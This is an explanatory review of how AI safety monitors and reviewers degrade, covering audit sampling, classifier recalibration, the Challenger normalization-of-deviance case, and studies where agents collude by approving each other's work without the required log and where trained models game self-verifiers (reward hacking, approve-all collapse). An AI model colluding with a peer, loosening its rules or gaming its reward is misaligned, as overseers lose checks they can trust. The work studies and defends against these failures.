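Ensign and colleagues correct the feedback loop by discarding some of the incidents police find. If 90 percent of patrols go to area A, the urn model drops 90 percent of the incidents found there and 10 percent of those found in area B. The model then converges to the true ratio of crime between the two areas. The correction also worked in simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, though the predictions stayed noisy. The researchers warn that the correction may fail if officers don't find crime in proportion to how much there is.

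A company creates the same loop if it sends its reviewers mostly to the departments where its monitor has found the most deviance. The correction resembles importance weighting, which failed for card fraud. The correction works in the urn because each area always has some chance of a visit, and that chance is known. If the monitor uses a fixed threshold, sessions that score below it have no chance of review. Weighting cannot recover information about sessions that nobody examines, so some of the review has to be random.

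### What a random audit costs

If a share p of the unflagged sessions are misses, the chance that n randomly chosen ones include no miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, the auditor needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

With 20 misses among 9,870 sessions, p is about 0.2 percent and n is roughly 1,480, more than eleven times the 130 flagged sessions that reviewers already handle. (Sampling without repeats from a single week lowers n to about 1,370.) Even an audit of this size gives only a rough estimate. It finds three misses on average, and finding three is compatible with about 4 to 58 misses in the week, or a recall between 34 and 88 percent.

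The company could spread the audit over ten weeks, at about 150 sessions a week, but it would then have to assume that the miss rate stays the same throughout. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proves that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Until new labels arrive, any set of past labels and current scores is equally consistent with all of the payments the system is now approving being fraudulent and with none of them being fraudulent.

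Deng therefore makes the assumption explicit. A bank may automate a decision only if

U + L × (average age of the audits) ≤ the highest error rate the bank accepts,

where U is an upper bound on the error rate from past random audits and L is how fast the bank assumes the error rate could rise. When an audit finds no errors, U comes from the same formula as above, so 1,480 clean audits support a claim of at most 0.2 percent misses. If the company allows for a rise of 0.05 percentage points a week and its audits are four weeks old on average, the claim weakens to 0.4 percent. Deng's method checks many thresholds and dates at once, so it demands more evidence for each.

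In simulated audits on three financial datasets, with L set to zero, the method automated between 67 and 84 percent of decisions. People still had to review 24 to 46 percent of cases, including the audits. With too few audits, the bank had to wait longer to automate, and with too many, the extra audits increased the total workload.

Staff may also resist auditing. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect investigators to ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine, because each check takes time away from a suspicious payment. Auditing mainly the highest-scoring unflagged sessions could reduce the number of audits needed. If 15 of the 20 misses were among the top 1,000, about 200 audits there would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But a monitor with a blind spot may give its lowest scores to the sessions it wrongly clears, so some lower-scoring sessions need auditing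 too.

Another way to limit the number of audits is to audit more often when the traffic looks unusual. *MLDEMON* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022) does this but never lets the audit rate fall to zero, because accuracy can drop without any visible change in the inputs. Across eight data streams, its method estimated accuracy better for the same number of labels than a fixed schedule or audits triggered only by anomalies. The anomaly-triggered audits sometimes did worse than the fixed schedule. Planted test cases take less work than random audits, but they measure recall only for the kinds of harm that somebody thought to plant.

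### Overfitting to one deployment

Even correct labels can mislead a monitor if there are few of them. The coding agent's reviewers confirm about 30 deviant sessions a week. If 20 come from one project, the monitor may learn to recognise that project rather than deviant behaviour. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues removed card numbers from their classifiers' inputs for this reason. Some cards in their records had several frauds, so a classifier could have scored well by memorising those cards. This would not help in real use, because the bank blocks a card once it detects the first fraud.

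*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) shows how easily a model can appear to separate groups that don't systematically differ. Leong took 500 prompts of the same kind, each represented by 768 numbers from inside a safety classifier, and split them at random into two groups. A simple statistical model still told the groups apart with 94 percent accuracy on the prompts it was fitted to. On prompts held back from the fitting, its AUROC was 0.53, close to chance.

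A monitor can pass a poorly designed test in the same way. If engineers shuffle two months of sessions and hold back a tenth of them, the test set contains the same users, projects and habits as the training set. It is better to train the monitor on the first eight weeks, using only labels that existed when the eighth week ended, and test it on the ninth. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues criticise most earlier fraud research for assuming that every label arrives the next day. Near-copies also have to stay on the same side of the split. The experiments in *LiSA*, the method that turns user reports into rules for a fixed guardrail, do this with all variants of a scenario.

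A split by time isn't enough if the same version of the agent ran for all nine weeks. The monitor may have learned how that version words its commands or how often it retries them, which would raise its test score. Engineers therefore also need to hold back all sessions from at least one model version. Dubey's monitor failed when the agent's language model changed, a problem that a test on a single version can miss. The labels in the held-back data should include random audits, because measured recall would again be 100 percent if the labels came only from flags.

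An adaptive monitor needs repeated tests because its next update can undo a good result. The same is true of self-evolving agents, but a survey by Chen and colleagues found little research that tests them again after they resume adapting.

### Recalibration after a change

When the company replaces the agent's model, it soon has thousands of new sessions but almost no labels for them. Old examples of deviance may not resemble what the new version does wrong. The company may be tempted to adjust the monitor using only the unlabelled sessions.

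Leong tested such an adjustment on four safety classifiers. The evidence is indirect because the classifiers screened user prompts, and the prompts changed rather than a monitored model. Each classifier had an extra layer that could output "harmless", "harmful", both or neither. The layer was set, using 300 old labelled prompts, to include the correct label 90 percent of the time. When the traffic changed, it gave more weight to old prompts that resembled the new ones, which required no new labels. The table shows how often the output included the correct label when the new prompts were paraphrased harmful requests.

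| Classifier | Before the change | After, without reweighting | After, with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91.0% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89.0% | 17.5% | 19.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19.0% | 19.5% |

Reweighting helped DeBERTa a great deal but barely helped the other three, because of the kind of overfitting Leong demonstrated with the random groups. To compute the weights, a statistical model estimates how much each old prompt resembles the new traffic. With hundreds or thousands of numbers per prompt, the model separated old from new perfectly, so every old prompt received the same minimum weight, which is equivalent to not reweighting at all. This failure produced no error message, and the effective sample size, a common check, was at its best possible value.

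Compressing each prompt to 32 numbers beforehand solved the problem for two classifiers in a test with real jailbreak prompts. The share of answers that included the correct label rose from 55.5 to 88.5 percent for Llama Guard and from 69 to 89.5 percent for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, the weights became useless again for both. Leong didn't repeat this measurement for paraphrases. The tests were also harsh, because the old labelled prompts were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, a change that reweighting cannot correct for.

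Leong had better results with a simpler recalibration of a drift alarm that compares recent scores with a fixed reference. The alarm had a false-alarm rate of 4.3 percent on uniform harmless traffic and 23.4 percent on a mix that included code and creative writing. Resetting its threshold on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6 percent. However, Leong had already removed every prompt that the classifier scored as probably harmful, including 62 percent of the creative writing, so what counted as normal traffic depended partly on the classifier's own verdicts. An operator who recalibrates a monitor this way needs a labelled random sample of the new traffic to check whether the recalibration worked.

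### Learning cautiously from user reports

Users can supply labels that don't depend on the monitor's flags, but their reports are few and sometimes wrong. LiSA deals with this by making each general rule earn its place. It counts the cases that support a rule, s, and those that contradict it, c, and computes a cautious estimate of the rule's reliability:

confidence = the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution.

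A rule reaches the guardrail only if its confidence is at least 0.55. If no cases contradict the rule, its confidence is 0.05^(1/(s + 1)), where s is the number of supporting cases. This gives 0.22 after one case, 0.549 after four and 0.61 after five. A rule therefore needs five supporting cases, or about seven if one case contradicts it. When similar cases have different correct answers, LiSA also writes narrower rules that describe the boundary between them, and these skip the confidence test.

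The researchers simulated 5 to 10 days of use on three sets of privacy and agent-safety cases, with 50 or 60 cases a day. The table shows the average F1 score, out of 100, on the last day when all reports were correct and when a random 20 percent had the wrong label.

| Method | Correct reports | 20% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail without adaptation | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| ReasoningBank (general rules, no confidence test) | 93.6 | 85.7 |
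| LiSA | 96.2 | 91.7 |

LiSA's advantage over ReasoningBank came mostly from its narrower rules when the reports were correct. The confidence test mattered more when labels were wrong, and without it LiSA scored only 85.4.

These results depend on the simulation's assumptions that users report every mistake, including every harmful action the guardrail allows, and that wrong labels are spread at random. Real reports are likely to be lopsided, because users have a reason to complain when the guardrail blocks legitimate work but not when it allows something harmful they asked for. If users report only blocked work, every new rule will make the guardrail more permissive. No reports will contradict these rules, and five similar complaints are enough to put one into use. LiSA lets operators require more evidence for permissive rules than for restrictive ones, but the experiments were too short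 to show whether this helps. Random audits of allowed actions could supply the missing counterevidence.

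## How reviewers learn to approve without checking

Reviewers can see the warning signs and still come to approve something dangerous. The best-known example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, were supposed to seal each joint, and for more than four years engineers had been finding burnt O-rings in boosters recovered after flights.

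### Seal damage from one flight to the next

The original design of the space shuttle's boosters allowed for no damage to the rings that sealed their joints. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. In 1986, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that when gas did burn them, both organisations raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

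On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burnt 0.053 inches into a primary ring, the first of the two in its joint. Nobody mentioned the damage at the formal review before the next flight. In February 1984, gas damaged two primary rings on a single flight. Thiokol had calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had held in a laboratory test, so NASA approved the next flight on a margin of about 5 percent. In January 1985, after the coldest launch yet, engineers found soot behind several primary rings and, for the first time, signs of heat on a secondary ring, the backup. Thiokol said this condition was "not desirable but is acceptable".

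On a flight three months later, a primary ring failed to seal at all and lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the calculated maximum. Gas burnt into the backup ring too, but it held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, imposed a launch constraint, meaning the shuttle couldn't fly until someone solved the problem or justified flying with it. He then waived the constraint for each of the next six flights. He told the Presidential Commission that the constraint required checking whether the latest damage was "within our experience base". Each damaged flight enlarged that base, much as each accepted session moves an adaptive monitor's average.

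One of the inspections probably added to the damage. Technicians tested the rings before launch by forcing air into the joint, which could blow holes in the protective putty and let jets of hot gas through at ignition. As they raised the test pressure in the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 percent. Engineers knew of the link, but they kept the higher pressure and accepted more damage because at low pressure the putty could hide a ring that wasn't sealing.

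On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying because of the forecast cold. The managers looked at the temperatures of earlier flights with O-ring damage, which ranged from 53 to 75 degrees Fahrenheit and showed no clear pattern, but left out the flights without damage. With those included, damage had occurred on 3 of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or above and on all four flights at 63 degrees or below. The joint was at about 31 degrees when Challenger took off. The Presidential Commission also noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety engineer to that night's teleconference.

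### Why each decision looked reasonable

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared the decisions to "a kind of Russian roulette" in which NASA took each safe return as a reason to lower its standards a little. Vaughan, who developed the idea of normalization of deviance from this case, disagrees about what the managers believed. She writes, as quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, that nobody was playing Russian roulette, because engineering analysis and a run of safe flights had convinced the staff that it was safe to fly.

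In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan breaks each round of this process into five steps. A flight produces a sign of danger, NASA formally acknowledges it, engineers review the evidence, NASA formally accepts the risk, and the shuttle flies again. The next round starts from the standard set in the previous one, so nobody compares the current damage with the original expectation that there would be no damage.

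Vaughan, in *System Effects*, a later comparison of NASA's two shuttle accidents, explains why signs of danger caused so little alarm. After a flight with booster damage, the next often had none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Other damage came from conditions that seemed unlikely to return, such as the record cold of January 1985. Once damage appeared on flight after flight, engineers took it as evidence that the boosters were behaving as predicted.

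NASA's four-level review was supposed to challenge such judgements. But the higher levels depended on analysis from the engineers below them, so the review tended to confirm earlier decisions. In February 1985 Thiokol prepared an 18-page analysis that named cold as a risk. The version that reached the top level was a one-page chart that didn't mention temperature.

The safe returns were also weaker evidence than they seemed. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger's last flight. By the formula for random audits in the previous section, that record is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12 percent. People tend to overlook the risk in a decision that turns out well. The management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley described a manager's decisions on a space project to volunteers and varied only how the mission ended. The volunteers rated the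 manager about as highly when luck had averted a disaster as when nothing had gone wrong, and lower when the mission failed.

Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recalls choosing the Challenger disaster as an example of organisational misconduct. But more than a year into the research, Vaughan checked the three most controversial cases of apparent rule-breaking against NASA's written procedures and found that the staff had followed them. After working through a collection of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of 160 government interviews, Vaughan concluded that the cause was "mistake, not misconduct".

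Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, finds most of Vaughan's account persuasive but objects that people can follow the rules and still act in bad faith, so evidence that they followed the rules doesn't settle whether they acted in good faith. Vaughan also had limited access to events at Thiokol, where engineers may have been more worried than the official record suggests. Some testimony supports this. The Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that a seal failure could cost lives, and a colleague, Robert Ebeling, thought the company should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the seals. When the commission asked whether Ebeling had voiced this concern, the answer was "Unfortunately, not to the right people." Meiksins suggests that a contractor may have found it hard to contradict its customer. *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre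 responsible for the boosters, records the commission's harsher conclusion that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

This dispute is about motives. Vaughan agrees that NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk", as she says in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, and a monitor could do the same without any motive. NASA continued to do this after the disaster. Engineers came to accept pieces of foam breaking off the fuel tank during launch, until one fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia in 2003. NASA had rewritten its review procedures after Challenger, but Vaughan points out that its safety offices still got their money from the programmes they were supposed to check.

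### Two AI agents that check each other's work

AI agents can go through a similar process in ten rounds. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) study this in *PROVE*, using a game that Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang introduced earlier that year. In each round, called an episode, two agents work on separate tasks, such as analysing code or extracting records, while their tools log everything they do. The agents then exchange messages five times, and each decides whether to accept or reject the other's work. An agent may accept only after receiving the other's complete, unaltered log. Both agents then receive feedback and write private notes to keep for later episodes.

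The log normally has between 3,000 and 17,000 characters, but each message can have at most 200. The complete log therefore never arrives, and an agent that follows the rule has to reject every time. The pair earns 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was correct, whether or not the agent followed the rule. With Qwen3.6-27B, the model Luo and colleagues used, the work is correct about 87 percent of the time, so an agent that follows the rule usually learns that its verdict was wrong.

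Luo and colleagues report that in the original study, agents from ten models came to accept each other's work without the log in 93.6 percent of runs. They call this collusion, although nobody told the agents to cheat and their use of the word doesn't require a secret plan. The table compares the models on the ten task sequences reserved for testing.

| Model | Episodes in which both agents accepted without the log | Runs with at least one such episode | Tasks solved correctly |
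|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85% | 100% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 100% | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 100% | 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 100% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72% | 100% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68% | 100% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% | 90% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 100% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 90% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 40% | 86.0% |

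The five models that solved the most tasks all colluded in at least 68 percent of episodes. The others ranged from 14 to 85 percent, so skill explains only part of the variation in collusion. The sample is also small, with ten runs per model.

In the first episode, agents never accept each other's work without the log. They usually loosen this rule in their private notes before they break it. After three rejections, one agent wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and then accepted. In the original study's runs, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a note loosening the rule before they first broke it. Agents that had been rejecting switched to accepting in 63.8 percent of cases after such a note and in 11.4 percent after any other note. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2 percent and zero.

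When Luo and colleagues ran Qwen3.6 themselves, about 30 percent of agents gave in after their first rejection was marked wrong. Of those that held out until a third rejection was marked wrong, 83 percent then gave in. Agents that had accepted without the log and earned points for it did so again in the next episode 98 percent of the time. Every agent had broken the rule by the sixth episode.

Some of the notes fit Vaughan's account of Challenger well. In one, an agent reasoned that since nobody could send the complete log, the rule must really require "sufficient evidence". Other notes are closer to Feynman's account. After seven rejections, an agent that Luo and colleagues had trained to resist collusion still decided to accept its partner's work if the partner accepted its own, "prioritizing reward maximization".

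### Why blind approval earns more

Suppose the other agent's work is correct with probability p and the reviewer has no log to check. Accepting earns 10p points on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p), so accepting is better whenever p is above 1/2. At p = 0.87, accepting earns an average of 8.7 points and rejecting earns 1.3.

An obvious fix is to punish the reviewer for accepting bad work. Let a correct verdict earn 1 point and an incorrect one cost 1, with an extra penalty λ for accepting work that turns out to be wrong. The expected rewards are then

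accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)

reject: (1 − p) − p.

Accepting earns more if 2p > (1 − p)(2 + λ). Solving for λ shows that the penalty discourages blind acceptance only if

λ > (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

As the work gets more reliable, the required penalty rises steeply and checking becomes less valuable. Suppose that reading the log deducts k points from a reviewer's score and always reveals whether the work is correct. Reading it then earns 1 − k, which beats blind acceptance only if k < (1 − p)(2 + λ). The last column of the table gives that limit when there is no extra penalty.

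| Share of work that is correct | Penalty needed to deter blind acceptance | Highest cost at which checking pays, without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4 | 0.50 |
| 87% | about 11 | 0.26 |
| 95% | 36 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 196 | 0.02 |
| 99.9% | 1,996 | 0.002 |

The bottom row corresponds to the coding agent that has 10 harmful sessions in 10,000. If its operator rewards a monitor for verdicts that turn out right, the monitor does very well by approving everything. A penalty of 2,000 would change that, but to choose it the operator would have to know the rate of harm, which differs between tasks and changes over time. Luo and colleagues add that a penalty this large makes training unstable, because a few rare events dominate the reward.

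Users can create the same incentive when they correct a monitor. For example, a monitor might raise an alert whenever the coding agent skips a required security test. Users may mark these alerts as wrong because skipping the test caused no visible problem, even though the agent did break the rule. In Nautilus Compass, the drift monitor described earlier, nine "wrong" marks and one "right" would reduce the weight of the reference text behind the alert to about 4 percent of its original value.

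### Rewarding the evidence behind a verdict

One way to reduce collusion is to limit how much of the earlier episodes the agents can remember, as Shi, Zhang and Yang did. That also removes memories that agents need for long tasks. Luo and colleagues kept the memory and trained the agents with a different reward:

- 1 point for a correct verdict after the complete log has arrived
- −1 for an incorrect verdict after the complete log has arrived
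- 0 for rejecting work without the log
- −1 for accepting work without the log.

An agent without the log now does better by rejecting, regardless of p, so nobody has to estimate how reliable the work is or choose a penalty. Rejecting everything isn't the best strategy either, because an agent can earn a point by obtaining the log and judging the work correctly. A simple program checks whether the log arrived by comparing the messages with the original text. The log's arrival is therefore an anchor, meaning evidence that the agents can't influence by agreeing with each other.

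The researchers also applied this reward to messages, which received the average reward of the two verdicts that followed, and to private notes, which received the reward of the agent's next verdict. They rewarded agents for solving their own tasks as well. In a shorter training run without this task reward, agents solved 80.8 percent of their tasks instead of 86.7 percent and colluded in 25.0 percent of episodes instead of 8.3 percent.

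The full training used 192 games of six episodes each. Luo and colleagues then tested the agents on ten new sequences of ten episodes, with the original, misleading feedback still in place. Collusion fell from 65.0 to 1.0 percent of episodes. The agents solved 86.5 percent of tasks, compared with 87.0 percent before training, a difference well within the margin of error. Acceptance without the log, with each agent's verdicts counted separately, fell from 72.5 to 5.5 percent.

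The trained agents were still told that their rejections were wrong, and more than three times as often, because they kept rejecting. They responded with a note that loosened the rule in 32 percent of cases, compared with 78 percent before training. When they wrote such a note, they followed it in the next episode 9 percent of the time, down from 72 percent. The training worked even when an agent's partner was untrained. In these pairs, the trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5 percent of its verdicts, while the untrained agent still did so in 69 percent. Collusion also stayed at or below 1.7 percent when the researchers reworded the rule or changed the message limit.

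All of these tests used one model and one kind of game. The method also works only if a program can check the evidence that a rule was followed. For example, a company could use it to require a record that a security test passed, but not to require that a reviewer think carefully about a design.

### What happens when the log can be sent

The game may seem unfair because the agents can't obtain the evidence the rule requires, most of the work they reject is good, and neither available verdict lets them report that the rule is unworkable. A sensible person might also stop following it. If the unfairness fully explained the agents' behavior, they should stop approving unchecked work once they can send the log.

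Luo and colleagues ran the game under those conditions too, with the following results.

| Share of all verdicts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The complete log arrived | 50.0% | 58.5% |
| The agent accepted correct work with the log | 40.5% | 50.5% |
| The agent accepted work without the log | 47.5% | 33.0% |

Before training, the log failed to arrive in 100 of the 200 verdicts, and the agents accepted the work anyway in 95 of those 100. So agents can approve work without support even when the rule is possible to follow. These totals don't separate early episodes from late ones, so it's unclear whether the agents gradually learned to approve in this version or did so from the start.

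The remedy was also much weaker here. After training, agents without the log still accepted the work in 66 of 83 cases, partly because the program requires an almost exact copy of the log. More than a third of those acceptances followed a complete log in a slightly different format, and about another quarter followed at least 90 percent of the log. With a more lenient check that ignored formatting, acceptance without the log fell from 35 to 21 percent of all verdicts. Even by this measure, trained agents accepted about three quarters of the work with a missing log.

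The number of errors the agents caught changed even less. The published percentages imply that untrained agents accepted 18 of 26 incorrect answers when the log could be sent, and trained agents accepted 15 of 28. In seven of those 15 cases, the agents had already received the complete log. The reward made agents more likely to get the evidence before approving an answer, but it didn't ensure that they understood it.

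The 1.0 percent result therefore applies to a situation where the right answer was always to reject. A deployed monitor usually has some evidence and has to decide whether it is enough, so the weaker result is the better guide to deployment.

### People who review AI agents

Security specialists often describe the same decline in human reviewers. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer at Amazon Security, predicts that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions will do a good job at first and then an okay job, but that "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Brandwine compares them to nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but miss a real emergency after weeks of false alarms. The article gives no measurements to support the prediction.

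The comparison also combines two problems. A nurse who ignores an alarm after many false ones, which engineers call alarm fatigue, may still know exactly what counts as an emergency. A monitor with fewer false alarms would reduce this fatigue. The engineers Vaughan studied had a different problem. They did examine the burnt rings, but their idea of acceptable damage had changed. Checking the damage against the original standard might have helped them, but fewer alarms wouldn't have.

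Companies can relax their standards in this way too. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes an essay by Johann Rehberger, who argues that AI vendors gradually drop human oversight because "it worked last time". He worries that they mistake the absence of a successful attack for evidence of good security. His argument is a reasonable reading of the incentives and closely matches what Feynman said about NASA, but it doesn't measure how vendors behave.

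In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent and failures are harder to notice. This fits the formula above. They did their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test coding agents on research tasks. The scientists found results that looked correct but depended on shortcuts or misaligned data, which is good evidence that errors can be hard to see in a finished result. However, they examined the agents' work after each run and didn't watch continuously, so the fieldwork offers little evidence about how attention changes over a long shift.

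Anthropic's experiment measured how well people review an agent's actions, and its paid testers let most of the dangerous commands through. But each tester saw only one such command, so the result shows that attention was poor but doesn't show whether it had declined.

A company could test whether its own reviewers get worse during a shift by planting known bad actions at different points and comparing how many they catch. It could also judge reviewers by whether they examined the required evidence before approving an action, rather than by whether the action turned out to be harmless. Software can record that a reviewer opened a log, but trained agents approved seven errors with the complete log in front of them, which is a reason to also test whether the reviewer understood the log.

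## When monitor and model share training or weights

A language model can do a task and then, given a different prompt, check the result using the same weights. Researchers call the model in its checking role a verifier, and they often train both roles at once with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. This avoids running a second model, and the verifier can improve along with the answers it checks. But every training step that changes the answers also changes the verifier, so the model can influence the standard used to decide its own reward.

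### Two ways to raise the same reward

Suppose a model answers 60 percent of questions correctly, and its verifier approves 90 percent of the correct answers and 30 percent of the wrong ones. If each approval earns one point, the average reward is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. Training could raise this to 0.72 by making the model answer 70 percent of questions correctly. It could also reach 0.72 without improving the answers, by making the verifier approve 45 percent of the wrong ones. If the verifier approved everything, the average reward would be 1.0, more than the 0.9 that perfect answers would earn from the original verifier.

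With π(y) for the probability that the model gives answer y and v(y) for the probability that the verifier approves it, a small change in the weights changes the average reward R by

ΔR ≈ Σ v(y) Δπ(y) + Σ π(y) Δv(y).

The sum with Δπ is the change in reward from the model giving different answers, and the sum with Δv is the change from the verifier judging the same answers differently. If the verifier is a separate model with fixed weights, Δv is zero, so the reward can rise only if the answers change.

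Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, tested what happens when Δv is free to change. They trained Cohere's Command R7B to follow instructions with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points and avoiding a certain word. A different model turned each instruction into a checklist. Command R7B then answered yes or no to each item about its own response, and more yeses meant more reward. The researchers measured how well the model actually followed instructions with IFEval, a test of 541 prompts that a simple program can mark.

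The model's IFEval score fell from 73.9 percent to 55.1 percent over 400 training steps, while its measured reward rose. Dash and colleagues call this drop "consistent with always-yes collapse", in which the verifier approves nearly every item. The drop doesn't confirm that explanation, since a test score alone doesn't show what the verifier was approving.

A run with a frozen copy of the starting model as the verifier helps to explain the drop. After 200 steps, the score was 73.8 percent, almost unchanged from the start. The starting model was therefore too weak a verifier to improve its own answers much, but that weakness alone didn't make them worse in that run. Larger frozen verifiers from another developer raised the score to between 82 and 84 percent in the same number of steps.

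Dash and colleagues name a cause besides the incentive to be lenient. The verifier starts with the same biases as the model that writes the answers, so it may be most overconfident about the answers that the model produces most easily. It can do well on a general test and still judge these answers badly.

As part of their remedy, the researchers train the verifier on examples with known labels and on the model's recent answers. The verifier labels these answers by voting several times on each checklist item. An item counts as satisfied if at least 75 percent of the votes are yes and as failed if at most 37.5 percent are, and the researchers discard items in between. They also penalise yes votes on items from responses that failed the checklist as a whole. With labelled examples and the penalty, the model scored 75.6 percent on IFEval. Adding recent answers raised this to 76.3 percent, and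 increasing the votes from three to eight raised it to 77.0 percent.

That is a gain of about three points, compared with nine or ten from the larger frozen verifiers. The stabilised runs lasted only 100 steps, while the run that collapsed lasted 400, so it is unclear whether the safeguards would hold for longer. Making the penalty five times as strong lowered the score, possibly because it also suppressed deserved approvals.

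### A verifier that rejects everything

Pan, Yan and colleagues (*CoVerRL*, 2026) observed the opposite collapse while training models on maths problems without an answer key. In TTRL, an earlier method, the model solves each problem many times, and training treats its most common answer as correct. This works well at first, but it also makes the model more consistent, including in its mistakes. In their run of TTRL, the share of rewards that were correct fell from about 95 to 80 percent.

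A verifier might catch mistakes that the majority shares, so the researchers had the same model check the majority answer. They first combined TTRL with an existing method for training a model to check and revise its work. The verifier soon rejected almost every answer, right or wrong. The model's accuracy after revision fell from about 45 percent to almost zero, and the accuracy of its first attempts collapsed as well.

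Dash and colleagues' model earned more reward by approving. Pan and colleagues rewarded their verifier for verdicts that matched a label, so approving more answers did not automatically increase its reward. They attribute the problem to the training examples instead. Solutions that reach the majority answer tend to resemble each other, while wrong ones go wrong in many ways, and the verifier learned far more about the wrong ones.

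CoVerRL trains the verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, so a verifier that always gives the same verdict is right only half the time. It also changes the training algorithm. With both changes, the accuracy of one model's verdicts rose from 54.0 to 86.5 percent on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. This comparison doesn't separate the effects of the balanced data and the new algorithm.

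That figure is less reassuring for mistakes the model makes consistently. In the smallest model tested, the verifier rejected about 22 percent of wrong majority answers early in training and nearly 50 percent by the end, while it rejected around 5 percent of correct ones. In monitoring terms, the final result is a recall of about one half at a false-positive rate of around 5 percent.

A collapse into rejecting everything is easier to notice than a collapse into approving everything, because a monitor that flags every session would draw complaints within the hour. A monitor that approves every session can appear to work because harm is rare. If its approvals also count as reward, the agent's training statistics will improve too.

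### Why freezing the verifier isn't enough

A developer might try to avoid both collapses by giving the verifier its own fixed weights. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Cooper* with a small language model learning maths. A separate reward model scored each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. It was right 89 percent of the time on a benchmark of such comparisons.

Around step 120, the reward jumped almost to its maximum while accuracy on MATH500 fell from 58 percent to below 52. The language model had learned to earn high rewards without solving the problems, a behavior called reward hacking. The paper's results table lists an even lower accuracy for this run, 29.7 percent, compared with 54.6 percent before training.

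In another run, Hong and colleagues updated the reward model at every step. Accuracy reached 58 percent and the average reward stayed near 0.5. Each update used two answers to the same question. One was an answer from the language model that a rule-based checker had accepted, and the other was a copy of it that an assistant model had rewritten to end in a wrong result. The update reduces

loss = −log σ(R(correct) − R(wrong)),

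where R is the reward model's score and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the correct answer's score rises above that of the wrong one.

The reward model's accuracy on the benchmark stayed close to 89.7 percent throughout these updates. By that measure, the reward model that failed and the one that held up were almost equally good. They differed on the answers that the language model learned to write during training, which a fixed benchmark doesn't contain. A monitor's score on last year's test set is similarly weak evidence that the current agent hasn't found a way to evade the monitor.

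A frozen verifier can also fall behind the model it checks. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, trained a model to both solve and check maths problems and compared it with a version whose verifier stayed fixed. As the model's solutions improved, the fixed verifier's error rate rose above 35 percent, while the updated verifier's fell. On AIME 2025, a contest with 30 hard problems, the model solved 9.8 percent with the fixed verifier and 18.2 percent with the updated one. Li and colleagues explain that the fixed verifier keeps the starting model's ability while the answers it judges move beyond that level.

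These results give good reason for adaptation, but they come from verifiers that supply or filter a training signal. The model in training has thousands of chances to find a verifier error that earns reward. If a company uses a monitor only to flag sessions and never to train the agent, the agent is under much less pressure to exploit the monitor's errors. The monitor could still fall behind as the agent changes, as Dubey's did.

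### What kept the successful updates on track

Each row of the table compares a frozen verifier with an updated one in the same experiment. The tests differ between experiments, so results can't be compared across rows. In the first row, the frozen run lasted 200 steps and the updated run 100.

| Experiment | Weights | What the verifier learned from | Test | Frozen | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
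| Dash and colleagues | Shared | Labelled examples and its own repeated votes | IFEval | 73.8% | 77.0% |
| Pan and colleagues | Shared | The model's majority and least common answers | MATH500 | 64.6% | 71.9% |
| Hong and colleagues | Separate | Reference answers and a rule-based checker | MATH500 | 29.7% | 58.05% |
| Li and colleagues | Shared | Majority answers with at least 60% agreement, and answers it had selected itself | AIME 2025 | 9.8% | 18.2% |

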